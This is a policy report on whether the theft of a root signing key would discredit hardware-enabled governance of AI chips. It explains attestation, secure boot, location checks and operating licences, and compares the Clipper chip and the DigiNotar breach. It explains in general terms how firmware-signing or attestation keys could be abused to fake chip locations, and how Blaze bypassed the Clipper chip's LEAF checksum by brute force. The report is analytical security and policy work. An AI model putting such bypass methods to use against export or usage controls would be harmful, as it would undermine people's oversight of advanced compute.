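# Whether one root key compromise would discredit hardware-enabled AI chip governance

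## What a root key does in a governed AI chip, and what its loss would mean

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a computer chip, or into the low-level code that runs on it, that report or restrict how or where the chip's owner uses it. Researchers and legislators have proposed them for the specialised processors, many designed by the American company Nvidia, that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced of these processors to China, but an official who licenses an export has little way of knowing where the chip is a year later. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes smuggling through shell companies in Malaysia and other third countries, which buy the chips legally, relabel them, ship them on and disappear, sometimes after a single shipment of 10,000. A chip that could prove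 its location, or that stopped working without a current permit, would make this much harder.

In most designs the proof comes from cryptography, with a single key pair, the root key, at the top. If an outsider obtained the secret half, governments might abandon the whole approach, or the damage might stop at one generation of chips. No one has publicly reported the compromise of a root key that governs AI chips, and few if any such keys are in use yet. The evidence therefore comes from analogous cases in which the security of encryption chips, web certificates, identity cards or arms inspections failed or came into doubt. How well each analogy fits depends on what the key does.

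### Signatures, firmware and attestation

A digital signature relies on two matching numbers that a computer generates together, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one comma has changed. Working out the private key from the public key is, in practice, impossible. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true or that the signer is the key's rightful owner.

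Chipmakers use signatures to control firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's components. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes the public half of the root key, or a hash (a short fingerprint) of it, in the silicon and keeps the private half. When the chip powers up, a small program built into the circuit checks the firmware's signature and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. This process, called secure boot, is why a governance function could sit in firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that an owner can easily rewrite ordinary software but, without physically attacking the chip, can run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

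The root key seldom signs firmware directly. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), on the security chips in cars, describes the typical hierarchy, in which the root key authorises one or more intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. The chip checks both the authorisation and the firmware signature. This hierarchy lets the manufacturer keep the root's private key locked away and sign routine releases with a key it can replace.

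In attestation, the chip is instead the one being checked. It has its own private key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. When a remote party asks, the chip uses its private key to sign a report of its identity and the firmware it is running. The remote party checks the report against the certificate, and the certificate against the manufacturer's public key.

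Much of this is already on the market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on a report by the research institute RAND, describes Nvidia's H100 processor as having keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation. Nvidia added these features for customers who share machines in a cloud, and the RAND report warns that they do not protect the processor's operation from someone with physical access to it.

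### One location check, and one licence

A chip's export papers might place it in a data centre in Malaysia. To check, a trusted computer in Singapore, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number it has never used before, so that a recorded answer won't work. The chip signs the number and returns it with its certificate. The server checks the signatures and measures the delay. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer is less informative, because network congestion causes delay just as distance does. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough,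 at a total cost below $1 million over several years.

Strictly, the clock measures the distance to whatever holds the private key, which is the distance to the chip as long as the only copy of the key is inside it.

An operating licence requires more of the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, each controlling logic the chip needs to work. At power-on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to an authoriser, such as a domestic regulator or a group of treaty states. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, increases the allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops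 the logic it controls. The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a machine in a shielded room with no internet connection. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100, but no such chip exists.

### Three ways to fail

A thief with a firmware-signing key can produce altered firmware that chips accept as genuine because its signature is valid. The altered version might leave out the location check or the usage counter. The same stolen key works on every chip that trusts it.

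If someone steals an attestation key, the chips still work as designed, but the thief can make verifiers believe false reports, such as that a chip is in Malaysia when it is elsewhere, or that it runs approved firmware when it does not. A thief with one chip's key can forge reports about that chip only, while a thief with the key that signs the manufacturer's certificates could vouch for any number of chips, including some that do not exist.

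In an enforcement bypass, someone exploits a gap in the control without stealing a key. The gap might be a flaw in the counting logic. A more ordinary example is a forbidden customer who rents time over the internet on a chip that never leaves its approved site. The location check correctly places the chip at that site, but it doesn't show who is using it.

On chips already sold, false attestations are the easiest of these to repair, because the repair happens mostly on the verifiers' own computers. The verifiers revoke the stolen key, meaning they stop accepting it. If the thief took the certificate-signing key, the manufacturer needs a new one and must recertify the genuine chips, which is feasible if it recorded each chip's public key. Fixing a bypass may require only a firmware update if the gap is in firmware, but it requires new silicon if the gap is in the circuit and new legislation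 if the gap is in the law.

A stolen firmware-signing key is harder to deal with. The manufacturer can use the root key to authorise a replacement and revoke the stolen one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that stolen keys need not leave permanent vulnerabilities, because revocation is a common function of cryptographic systems. That holds for keys below the root, provided the revocation reaches the chip. Unlike a car owner, who wants security updates, the owner of a smuggled processor will avoid them and keep the old firmware for as long as the chip runs without outside authorisation. Revocation therefore works best where the chip needs regular licences, which the authoriser can withhold until the owner installs the update.

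No higher key can revoke the root key. The chip checks its manufacturer's signatures only against the public half of the root key, which is in the silicon and cannot be changed without changing the chip. If an outsider obtains the private half, or gets into the system that signs with it, the chip cannot distinguish the outsider's signatures from the manufacturer's. Either party could then sign an order to stop trusting a key, and the outsider could authorise new intermediate keys as fast as the manufacturer revokes them.

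Designers can limit the damage from a stolen root key, but only before the chip ships. They can fix several root public keys in the silicon, each with a fuse to retire it. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together, so that stealing one party's key is not enough, and giving different batches of chips different keys, so that a theft does not compromise every chip. Using different keys for different batches conflicts somewhat with Petrie's preference for wiring the key into the circuit pattern, because every chip made from one pattern shares the same key, and changing the key means changing the pattern. For chips already sold with a single root key, the remedies lie outside the chip. Verifiers can disregard the chips' reports, and inspectors can count the machines in person.

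Buyers may fear the opposite accident more. Petrie notes that if someone destroyed every copy of the private keys that sign licences, the chips would stop working permanently.

### Technical failure and discredit

The technical facts of a root key compromise, such as its date and the chips affected, don't determine how politicians would respond. Hardware-enabled governance would be discredited if it lost political support and didn't regain it after the repair, which could happen even without a theft. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that compulsory location checks would weaken the systems that the chips power, and Nvidia has likened built-in controls to the Clipper chip, an American encryption scheme of the 1990s in which the government held the keys. Such critics now lack an example to cite,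 and a theft would give them one.

Four signs of discredit are open to an outside observer:

- **The legal mandate.** A legislature repeals the requirement, or the executive waives it and does not restore it.
- **Participation by states.** Governments leave an agreement that relies on the chips, or refuse to join one.
- **Purchases.** Buyers who have a choice move to chips without the mechanism.
- **Funding of the next generation.** Governments or chipmakers stop paying for the successor design.

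All four need to be measured some time after the repair, because a regulator who suspends a faulty check for six months is only being careful. Purchases are the noisiest measure, since Nvidia's sales to China could collapse because Congress forbids them or Beijing discourages them, even if no key is compromised. Funding changes slowly but may be the most informative. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts the computation a chip performs, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Such a programme needs backers for five and a half to eight years, and it can lose its funding in a budget round without anyone voting against it.

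### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari, of the University of Chester, sorted 20 governance mechanisms by readiness in April 2026. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" that the job needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means plausible but without a working prototype, and "speculative" means a concept with no clear route to construction. These are the grades that bear most on root keys and their substitutes:

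| Mechanism | Grade |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D |
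| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Training runs that several parties must sign for | Speculative |

The grades rest on published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The market for software location checks has changed since then. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia put the coverage at more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed what happens to a customer who fails to comply. Fleet Intelligence is a reporting tool, and so far it is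 Nvidia's sales conditions that make it compulsory.

The next law may be the Chip Security Act, which has become milder since it was introduced. The original text, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable. A House committee approved a substitute 42 to 0 that month, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

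In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that go abroad. The department chooses the mechanism, and the options include a periodic on-site audit, a location check through a landmark server, and a periodic statement from an American company that controls the chips. The text calls this statement an attestation, but it need not involve cryptography. The text does not direct the department to demand a kill switch or a location check that requires physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

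The June text also makes some provision for failure. Exporters may have to report failed checks and signs of tampering, and the department must estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. The department can add stronger mechanisms later. It can also waive the requirements on grounds of competitiveness and national security, after 30 days' notice to Congress, and the mandate could be quietly abandoned this way. The audits are a weaker fallback than they sound. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, fairly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits in the March version need not be unannounced, and a smuggler who is warned can move the evidence.

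By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland wrote in *Business Standard* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final package, with minimal changes according to unnamed sources. At that point Congress had not released the final text or passed the package, but it was likely to pass because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

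Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, said his colleagues' support had grown after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. The alleged failure involved people and paperwork, so it is weak evidence about how legislators would respond to a stolen key, but it does show them responding to a breach by demanding more control.

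Location verification under the Act is much more limited than a treaty enforced by chips. One government checks exports of its own companies' products, and no chip stops working. If somebody stole the key behind the location checks, the department could turn to audits under the same law. Foster says he will propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Under that bill, a stolen licensing key would let diverted chips run, and an audit could find them but not switch them off. The treaty proposals go further because a government would have to believe reports from chips in a rival's data centres, or run its own chips on licences that other governments help to sign.

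## The Clipper chip and the end of key escrow

The Clipper chip, to which Nvidia has likened built-in controls, was an encryption chip that the United States government announced in April 1993. It scrambled telephone calls with a strong cipher. Under a scheme called key escrow, two government agencies between them held a copy of every chip's key so that police with a court order could still listen. In 1994 a researcher showed that people could use the cipher while preventing the police from listening, and by the end of the decade the government had given up on escrow. The events of the 1990s give only limited support to the idea that a technical flaw ended the policy, and that a flaw in governed AI chips would end chip governance.

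### How the escrow worked

Matt Blaze, who found the flaw, was then starting his career at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research division. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) explains that Americans could encrypt as strongly as they liked at home, but the law classed encryption products as munitions, so manufacturers needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The government made it clear that it would not license encryption it couldn't break.

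In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, an established commercial cipher. Officials worried that criminals would buy it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops on foreign communications, hurriedly designed a substitute chip that would let the government decrypt wiretapped calls. The government persuaded AT&T to rebuild the product around this chip and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the old ones. Other manufacturers also had an incentive to adopt the chip, because they could freely export products that used it.

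The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was an NSA design with an 80-bit key, and the government kept it secret. For each call, the two devices agreed on a new key, the session key. Before a chip would decrypt anything, it had to receive a block of 128 bits from the chip at the other end. This block was the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, and it had three parts:

- **32 bits** for the serial number of the sending chip.
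- **80 bits** for the session key, which the chip encrypted with a "unit key" of its own.
- **16 bits** for a checksum, a short number that the chip computed from the session key and other details of the call, so that the receiving chip could tell whether the LEAF belonged to that call.

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key", which was the same in every Clipper chip.

To listen to a call, the police first had to record it along with its LEAF. A decoding machine containing the family key decrypted the LEAF and read the chip's serial number, which the police sent to the two escrow agents. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency in the Commerce Department that sets federal computer standards, and the other was in the Treasury, according to the MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, a television programme. Each agent held one 80-bit number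 for each chip. The unit key had a 1 wherever the two numbers differed and a 0 wherever they matched. One number alone was useless, because every possible unit key remained equally likely. With the unit key, the police could decrypt the session key and then use it to decrypt the call.

The escrow system needed secure storage and staff. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that made the design a federal standard, estimated that the system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

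Nobody could change the unit key or the family key once the chip was programmed. A Senate subcommittee asked about this in June 1994, and NIST (1994) replied that a user who could replace the unit key might be able to defeat the LEAF. Designers of governed AI chips fix the root public key in silicon for much the same reason, because the control has to bind the chip's owner. The subcommittee also asked what a thief could do with the family key, and NIST answered that the thief could learn only the serial numbers of the chips on a call. That answer seems incomplete, because a thief who also knew the secret checksum method could presumably have forged LEAFs that every chip would accept.

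The family key was therefore the closest thing in Clipper to the root key of an AI chip. The escrowed unit keys were more dangerous to users, because anyone who copied both agents' databases could have decrypted the calls of every Clipper owner, including calls recorded years before. A root key for AI chips does not create this risk because it is used for signing, not decryption.

### A search through 65,536 possibilities

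NSA staff briefed Bell Labs on the system, and Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin posted a factual summary online. The NSA then invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him samples of a newer product, the Tessera card. It plugged into a personal computer and had a chip with all of Clipper's functions, so Blaze could write programs that sent the chip any data he liked. He wanted to know how the chip forced its user to send a genuine LEAF.

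A receiving chip had no list of other chips' serial numbers or unit keys, so it couldn't tell whether a serial number was real or whether the police could recover the session key from the LEAF. It could check only the checksum. Blaze tried LEAFs with a single bit changed, and the chip refused them wherever the change was. It also refused genuine LEAFs from earlier sessions.

Blaze could get past the 16-bit checksum by guessing. It has 65,536 possible values, so a string of 128 random bits has about one chance in 65,536 of passing. He could generate random strings and have his own chip test each one until it accepted one. The search takes 65,536 tries on average. The chance of success within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^*n*, or about 63% after 65,536 tries and 95% after three times as many. In his draft paper, Blaze gave the search time as 28 minutes.

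The user sent the random string in place of the real LEAF. The recipient needed no special equipment, because an ordinary chip accepted the string and decrypted the message. If the police decrypted this false LEAF with the family key, they found a meaningless serial number and 80 bits that did not yield the session key.

Blaze found a way to bypass the enforcement of key escrow. This harmed only the government and did not help outsiders eavesdrop on Clipper users. Nobody stole or leaked an escrowed key, the escrow agents' databases stayed secure, and Blaze never learned the family key or the details of Skipjack.

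A longer checksum would have made the search impractical, since a 32-bit one would have taken about three and a half years to beat at the speed of Blaze's card. NIST (1994) explained in a June technical fact sheet why the designers had settled for 16 bits. Manufacturers at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the LEAF could stop the devices from working. They later accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF was no longer than 128 bits. The session key took up 80 bits and the serial number 32, up from 25 so that several manufacturers could make chips, which left 16 for the checksum.

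### The front page, and the official replies

Blaze sent his draft to colleagues and to the NSA, and a copy reached the *New York Times*. Markoff (1994) reported the finding at the top of the front page on 2 June 1994, in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, and called it perhaps the most compelling criticism of Clipper so far. The NSA did not dispute the flaw. Blaze said that simple changes would fix it, but that the government might have to restart the design to make them. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist the government had chosen to help evaluate the technology, didn't think the finding undermined Clipper.

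NIST replied the same day with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which correctly pointed out that users' privacy was intact and quoted Blaze's own remark that 28 minutes was too long a delay at the start of a telephone call. NIST said that people who wanted to evade a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow, and that government researchers had known from the beginning that a determined user could defeat the LEAF.

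A spokesman for AT&T, which sold Clipper telephones, told the online newsletter CyberWire Dispatch (*Jacking in from the SNAFU Port*, 1994) that the weakness was in the Tessera card, which was still a prototype, and that Clipper telephones gave users no access to the LEAF. But David Maher, an AT&T security specialist, told Sharon Begley of *Newsweek* that the search took half an hour on average, so anyone with patience and a downloaded program could do it.

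Both men had a point. The checksum depends on the session key, and two telephones agree on a new session key for each call, so a caller can't prepare a false LEAF in advance, but someone sending an encrypted e-mail can wait while the computer searches for one. According to NIST's fact sheet, the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the Tessera card. If that is right, the product for which the flaw mattered most had a fix within two weeks of the *Times* story.

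NIST's remark about simpler alternatives, if taken seriously, did the policy more harm than the flaw itself. The agency told the Senate subcommittee that a user could encrypt a message with other software before passing it to the chip, and that the police could not detect this until they had obtained the escrowed key and removed the outer layer. An informed criminal could therefore always keep messages from the police. Clipper's value to the police depended on mass adoption, because it could catch only careless criminals, and only if the chip became so common that they used it without thinking.

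The reply also fit poorly with NIST's defense of Skipjack's secrecy in its February approval notice. NIST had claimed that secrecy prevented anyone from building devices that used the cipher without escrow. Blaze's method defeated the purpose of that secrecy by giving the strong cipher to people who wanted to avoid escrow, although NIST's claim was still strictly true because the method needed a genuine chip. Mark Holcomb of IBM asked Begley what else researchers might find if the government let them examine the cipher. A source at the NSA told CyberWire Dispatch that the paper was "a major embarrassment" but that the situation was containable.

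### Opposition came first

Most people with an opinion about Clipper already opposed it before the flaw became public. NIST proposed the standard in July 1993 and received 298 comments from companies, trade bodies and individuals, nearly all of them opposed to it. They disliked the secret cipher and the threat to privacy, and many feared that a voluntary standard would be a first step towards banning other encryption. The count is a poor guide to public opinion because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. The Commerce Department still approved the standard in February 1994 for voluntary use by federal agencies.

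That month, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR 1994) reported that its petition against Clipper had drawn more than 10,000 responses in two weeks. In early March, Yankelovich Partners polled 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN. Two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls was more important than the ability of the police to tap them, and 80% opposed Clipper after the interviewer described it (Time 1994). The poll is better evidence than the petition because its respondents didn't volunteer. But many of them had probably just heard of the chip for the first time, so their answers would have depended on the pollsters' description. Both results came about three months before anyone outside a small circle had heard of a flaw.

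### Vice President Gore's letter

On 20 July 1994, seven weeks after the front-page story, Vice President Al Gore (1994) wrote to Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress who wanted looser export controls on encryption and whose district included Microsoft. Gore said that Clipper would remain the standard for telephone communications. For computer and video networks, the administration would work with industry on a different escrow system, which could run in software and would not rely on a secret cipher. The new system would be voluntary and exportable, and private companies could hold the keys. The letter does not mention Blaze or the flaw.

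The press treated this as a defeat for the government. Markoff (1994), in *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology*, called it an abrupt reversal. The EFF's director, Jerry Berman, declared Clipper dead in a *Washington Post* story that the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Effort to Control Computer Data Encoding Ended* (1994). But Senator Patrick Leahy, a critic of Clipper, said in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter* (1994) that he saw "no change in policy" and that the administration had promised the same things in February.

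NIST's answers to the Senate mostly support Leahy's account. A working group that included industry members had already met several times to look for a software version of escrow, and NIST expected the research to take at least two or three years, so the new plan predated the news of the flaw. Gore's letter gave the plan more prominence and made the limits of Clipper explicit, which software companies had been pressing for. The Business Software Alliance's *BSA President Robert Holleyman Reaction Statement to Vice President Gore's Letter* (1994) credited the change to long negotiations with Cantwell and welcomed a new escrow system as long as it was practical. The flaw may have strengthened Cantwell's position in those negotiations, but neither side said so in public.

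### Five more years of key escrow

The government was still pursuing key escrow 15 months after the front-page story. At a government workshop in September 1995, officials collected ideas for a federal standard on software key escrow (Edwards, 1995). The scheme's name later changed to "key recovery", which emphasized helping owners who had lost their keys.

Expert opinion was moving away from key escrow. In 1993 Congress had authorised $800,000 for the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. The council's 1996 report recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government should try escrow in its own offices before promoting it aggressively to everyone else. In March 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines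 on cryptography. These allowed member governments to provide for lawful access to keys or decrypted text but did not ask them to, so they did little to help the US government make escrow an international norm.

Two months later eleven cryptographers, including Blaze, published a report on the risks of key recovery. They argued that any system able to give police rapid access to everyone's keys would be expensive and would create new weaknesses, however well designed. This objection was much broader than the one Blaze had raised in 1994, because a longer checksum would not have answered it.

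Key escrow ended when the government relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000. Those rules had been its main means of pushing companies towards escrow. Once companies could export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence, they had no reason to accept escrow.

Police managed without key escrow, at least for a while. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, which counted 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. He explains that a call or message exists in readable form on the computers at either end, and investigators learned to look there. These figures cover one year, before encrypted messaging became widespread, but they show that the government could lose a technical control and still achieve much of its purpose by other methods.

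### Foreign governments and buyers

The American electronics industry worried that foreigners would refuse to buy a telephone or computer to which the US government held the keys. CPSR (1993) had called such purchases unlikely when NIST first proposed the standard. When the Senate subcommittee asked what would make the chips attractive abroad, NIST answered that the most likely government customers were countries that lacked the technical sophistication to develop their own encryption and did not regard the United States as a primary threat. NIST thus came close to conceding that capable or wary governments would not buy the chips.

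It is impossible to know whether foreign customers would have rejected Clipper, because few products used it. According to Blaze, AT&T was the only company that ever produced a full product based on the escrow system. The belief that foreign buyers rejected Clipper therefore rests on predictions, though opponents and officials largely agreed on those predictions.

Britain also took up the idea of escrow, with the keys to be held in Britain. In 1994 the Prime Minister told the House of Commons that he envisaged no further restrictions on encryption. *The GCHQ Protocol and Its Problems* (Anderson and Roe, 1997) describes how government policy changed completely over the next two years. The government proposed to license "trusted third parties", companies that would manage their customers' encryption keys, but only if they escrowed the keys to its satisfaction. In March 1996 GCHQ, the British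 signals intelligence agency, issued an escrow design for government e-mail, and there were attempts to persuade other European countries to adopt it.

Anderson and Roe thought the design was poor, partly because replacing compromised keys posed serious problems. They also reported that British doctors distrusted officials' recommendation to manage the keys for medical records centrally. The doctors saw it as an attempt to undermine the independent bodies that register doctors.

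Britain, a close US ally, adopted the escrow approach after 1994, when it could easily have read about the flaw Blaze found. This suggests that his finding did not discredit escrow everywhere. The British case also shows that a government may welcome a control when it holds the keys itself, which differs from buying equipment whose keys someone else holds.

### Did the flaw kill the policy?

The best evidence that the flaw caused the administration's apparent retreat is that the retreat came 48 days after the story in the *Times*. But much else happened in those months. An MIT course overview, *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, lists the flaw as one of several embarrassments. Another was a patent claim by Silvio Micali, an MIT professor, on the technique of splitting keys between agents. NIST settled the claim by buying a licence.

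Blaze allows that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but thinks escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism. One reason is that each new user added a key to the escrow database, which made it more valuable to a thief as the programme grew. The other is that Clipper required a special chip in every device, while by the 1990s a programmer could add encryption to a product at almost no extra cost per copy. Clipper would have raised manufacturers' costs, and many of their customers preferred software encryption.

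Blaze would have more to gain from the opposite answer, since few researchers can claim to have ended a government programme with a single paper. But he had come to oppose escrow in general, which gave him some reason to say that no version could have worked, and he was writing 17 years later. Documents from the time support him, though. The 1993 comments already include industry's objections to the cost of hardware and to the secret cipher, as well as worries about the safety of the escrowed keys.

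Judged by the signs of discredit that apply to AI chips, Clipper was in trouble before its flaw became public in June 1994, and it did not collapse straight afterwards. Purchases were weak from the start, and much of the demand came from the government itself. The standard was voluntary, so there was no legal mandate to repeal. Work on a successor continued after the flaw was found and ended only when the government gave up its leverage over exports. The flaw probably sped up the retreat from Clipper, and it made the NSA's assurances about a secret design harder to believe. But key escrow lasted more than five years longer and failed largely because companies and their customers didn't want it.

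Clipper is not evidence of what would have happened to a popular scheme, or to one with a compromised key. If someone had stolen the escrow databases, users would have been the victims, and the political reaction might have been far harsher.

### What the comparison says about AI chips

In August 2025, while China was accusing Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that any hard-wired control is a single point of failure and an invitation to hackers, and that Clipper proved it. According to Nvidia, researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, the scheme created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and the mere existence of a government backdoor undermined users' confidence.

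The point about confidence is sound, and the comments and the poll support it. The point about central weaknesses is a fair criticism of the design, although no one is reported to have broken into the escrow databases. Nvidia's description of the flaw is misleading. Blaze's method let users escape the government's control. It gave a malicious outsider no power over anyone else's device, as both Blaze and NIST said at the time.

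The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, has replied to this kind of argument in a defence of the Chip Security Act. Its paper, *The Chip Security Act*, gives three differences from Clipper. First, a location check that times a signal needs a software update but no new hardware. Second, the check reveals where a chip is to within about 50 miles and gives no access to the data on it. Third, companies would run the checks openly and inform the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, whereas Clipper was a secret government design.

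The second difference matters most. People objected to Clipper because it let the state listen to them, and a stolen escrow key would have let a thief listen too. A thief with the key behind a location check could falsify a chip's location but could not read a customer's files. The key that signs firmware is more worrying, because its holder might load firmware that copies whatever the chip is processing, but Nvidia's current chips already depend on signed firmware. The Action Fund makes a similar point about attestation, which Nvidia already sells as a security feature and which the location check would build on. A location check therefore adds little danger for the chip's owner, though it gives smugglers a reason to try to steal the attestation keys.

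The Action Fund overstates its case in two places. It says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them. It also says that the chip's owner would control the location software, and cites Nvidia's remark that software under the user's control is not a backdoor. But Nvidia was talking about optional features. A check that the law requires is not optional in that sense, and a smuggler who owns the chip will switch it off.

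If someone switched off the mechanism on an AI chip, the chip would stop answering, which would give investigators a reason to look for it. A false LEAF gave no such warning. The receiving Clipper chip accepted it as valid, and the police could discover the deception only if they obtained permission to tap that user and tried to decrypt the call. Forged attestations from AI chips would likewise give verifiers no warning. On-site audits might still reveal that chips were missing, whereas the police could not have learned what people had said on Clipper telephones by inspecting the devices.

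Cost and easy substitutes, which did much to defeat Clipper, are also much weaker obstacles to location checks. A company that disliked Clipper could use encryption software at little or no cost, but one that dislikes location checks can't download a substitute for an H100 and may find rival processors slower or scarce. The check is cheap because it runs on hardware already in the chip. Distrust among foreign customers is the Clipper problem most likely to recur, especially in governments that can afford to develop their own chips.

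Nvidia's argument is stronger against operating licences. Anderson and Roe made a related distinction in 1997, when they objected to British plans that might have put signing keys in escrow. They wrote that a police officer who can read someone's bank statements may find evidence in them, but if the officer can forge that person's cheques without trace, there is no evidence at all. They worried more about remotely controlled equipment, such as power stations, where whoever holds the signing key can issue commands that look genuine. The key that signs operating licences is of this type. Splitting it among several signers, as Petrie suggests and as Clipper's designers did with each unit key, makes theft harder, but it also lets any signer whose consent is necessary withhold a licence.

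## DigiNotar: a certificate authority failed and web certificates survived

In July 2011 an intruder gained the use of signing keys at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites. Someone then used one of the forged certificates to spy on people in Iran. Because the intruder could produce signatures that browsers worldwide accepted as genuine, the breach resembles the compromise of a chip's root key much more closely than the Clipper flaw does, which let users escape a control. DigiNotar was bankrupt 23 days after the first public report of a forged certificate, but websites still rely on the kind of certificate it sold.

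### How browsers decide whom to trust

A secure website has a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain web address. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains how a browser checks a certificate. The authority's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the site's certificate. The browser ships with a list of root certificates and accepts the site if the chain of signatures leads back to one of them.

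This is the same hierarchy as in a chip, except that the browser has many roots and keeps them in software. The roots on Chrome's list belong to 43 owners. Any authority on such a list can vouch for any website, as Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* points out, so an error at one authority endangers sites that have never been its customers.

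### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a joint venture of notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report to the Dutch interior ministry, gives the fullest account of the breach.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The servers that issued certificates could not be reached directly from the internet, so the intruder tunnelled through other machines on the company's network and reached them on 1 July. The first forged certificate dates from 10 July. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. Some keys were evidently active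 during the break-in, because the intruder got certificates signed. A chipmaker could likewise lose control of its root key even if the key never left the module.

On 19 July staff repaired a broken automatic test, which then showed that the certificates issued did not match the office records. DigiNotar revoked the forgeries it found but missed one that covered every Google address. It hired a security firm and by the end of the month believed the matter was over. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists that failure first among the lessons of the case.

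On 28 August, 40 days after the discovery, a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a browser warning on a Google help forum. Chrome had detected the forged certificate only because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, dates the active abuse to 4–29 August, so it had begun more than three weeks before the post.

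Browsers that received the forged certificate commonly checked with DigiNotar's server whether it was still valid, so the company's logs recorded the victims' internet addresses. Fox-IT counted 298,140 addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A sample of the rest consisted mainly of relays that people use to hide their location. The number of victims is less certain, because several people can share an address and one person can use more than one. The attacker may have read the victims' email and collected their passwords.

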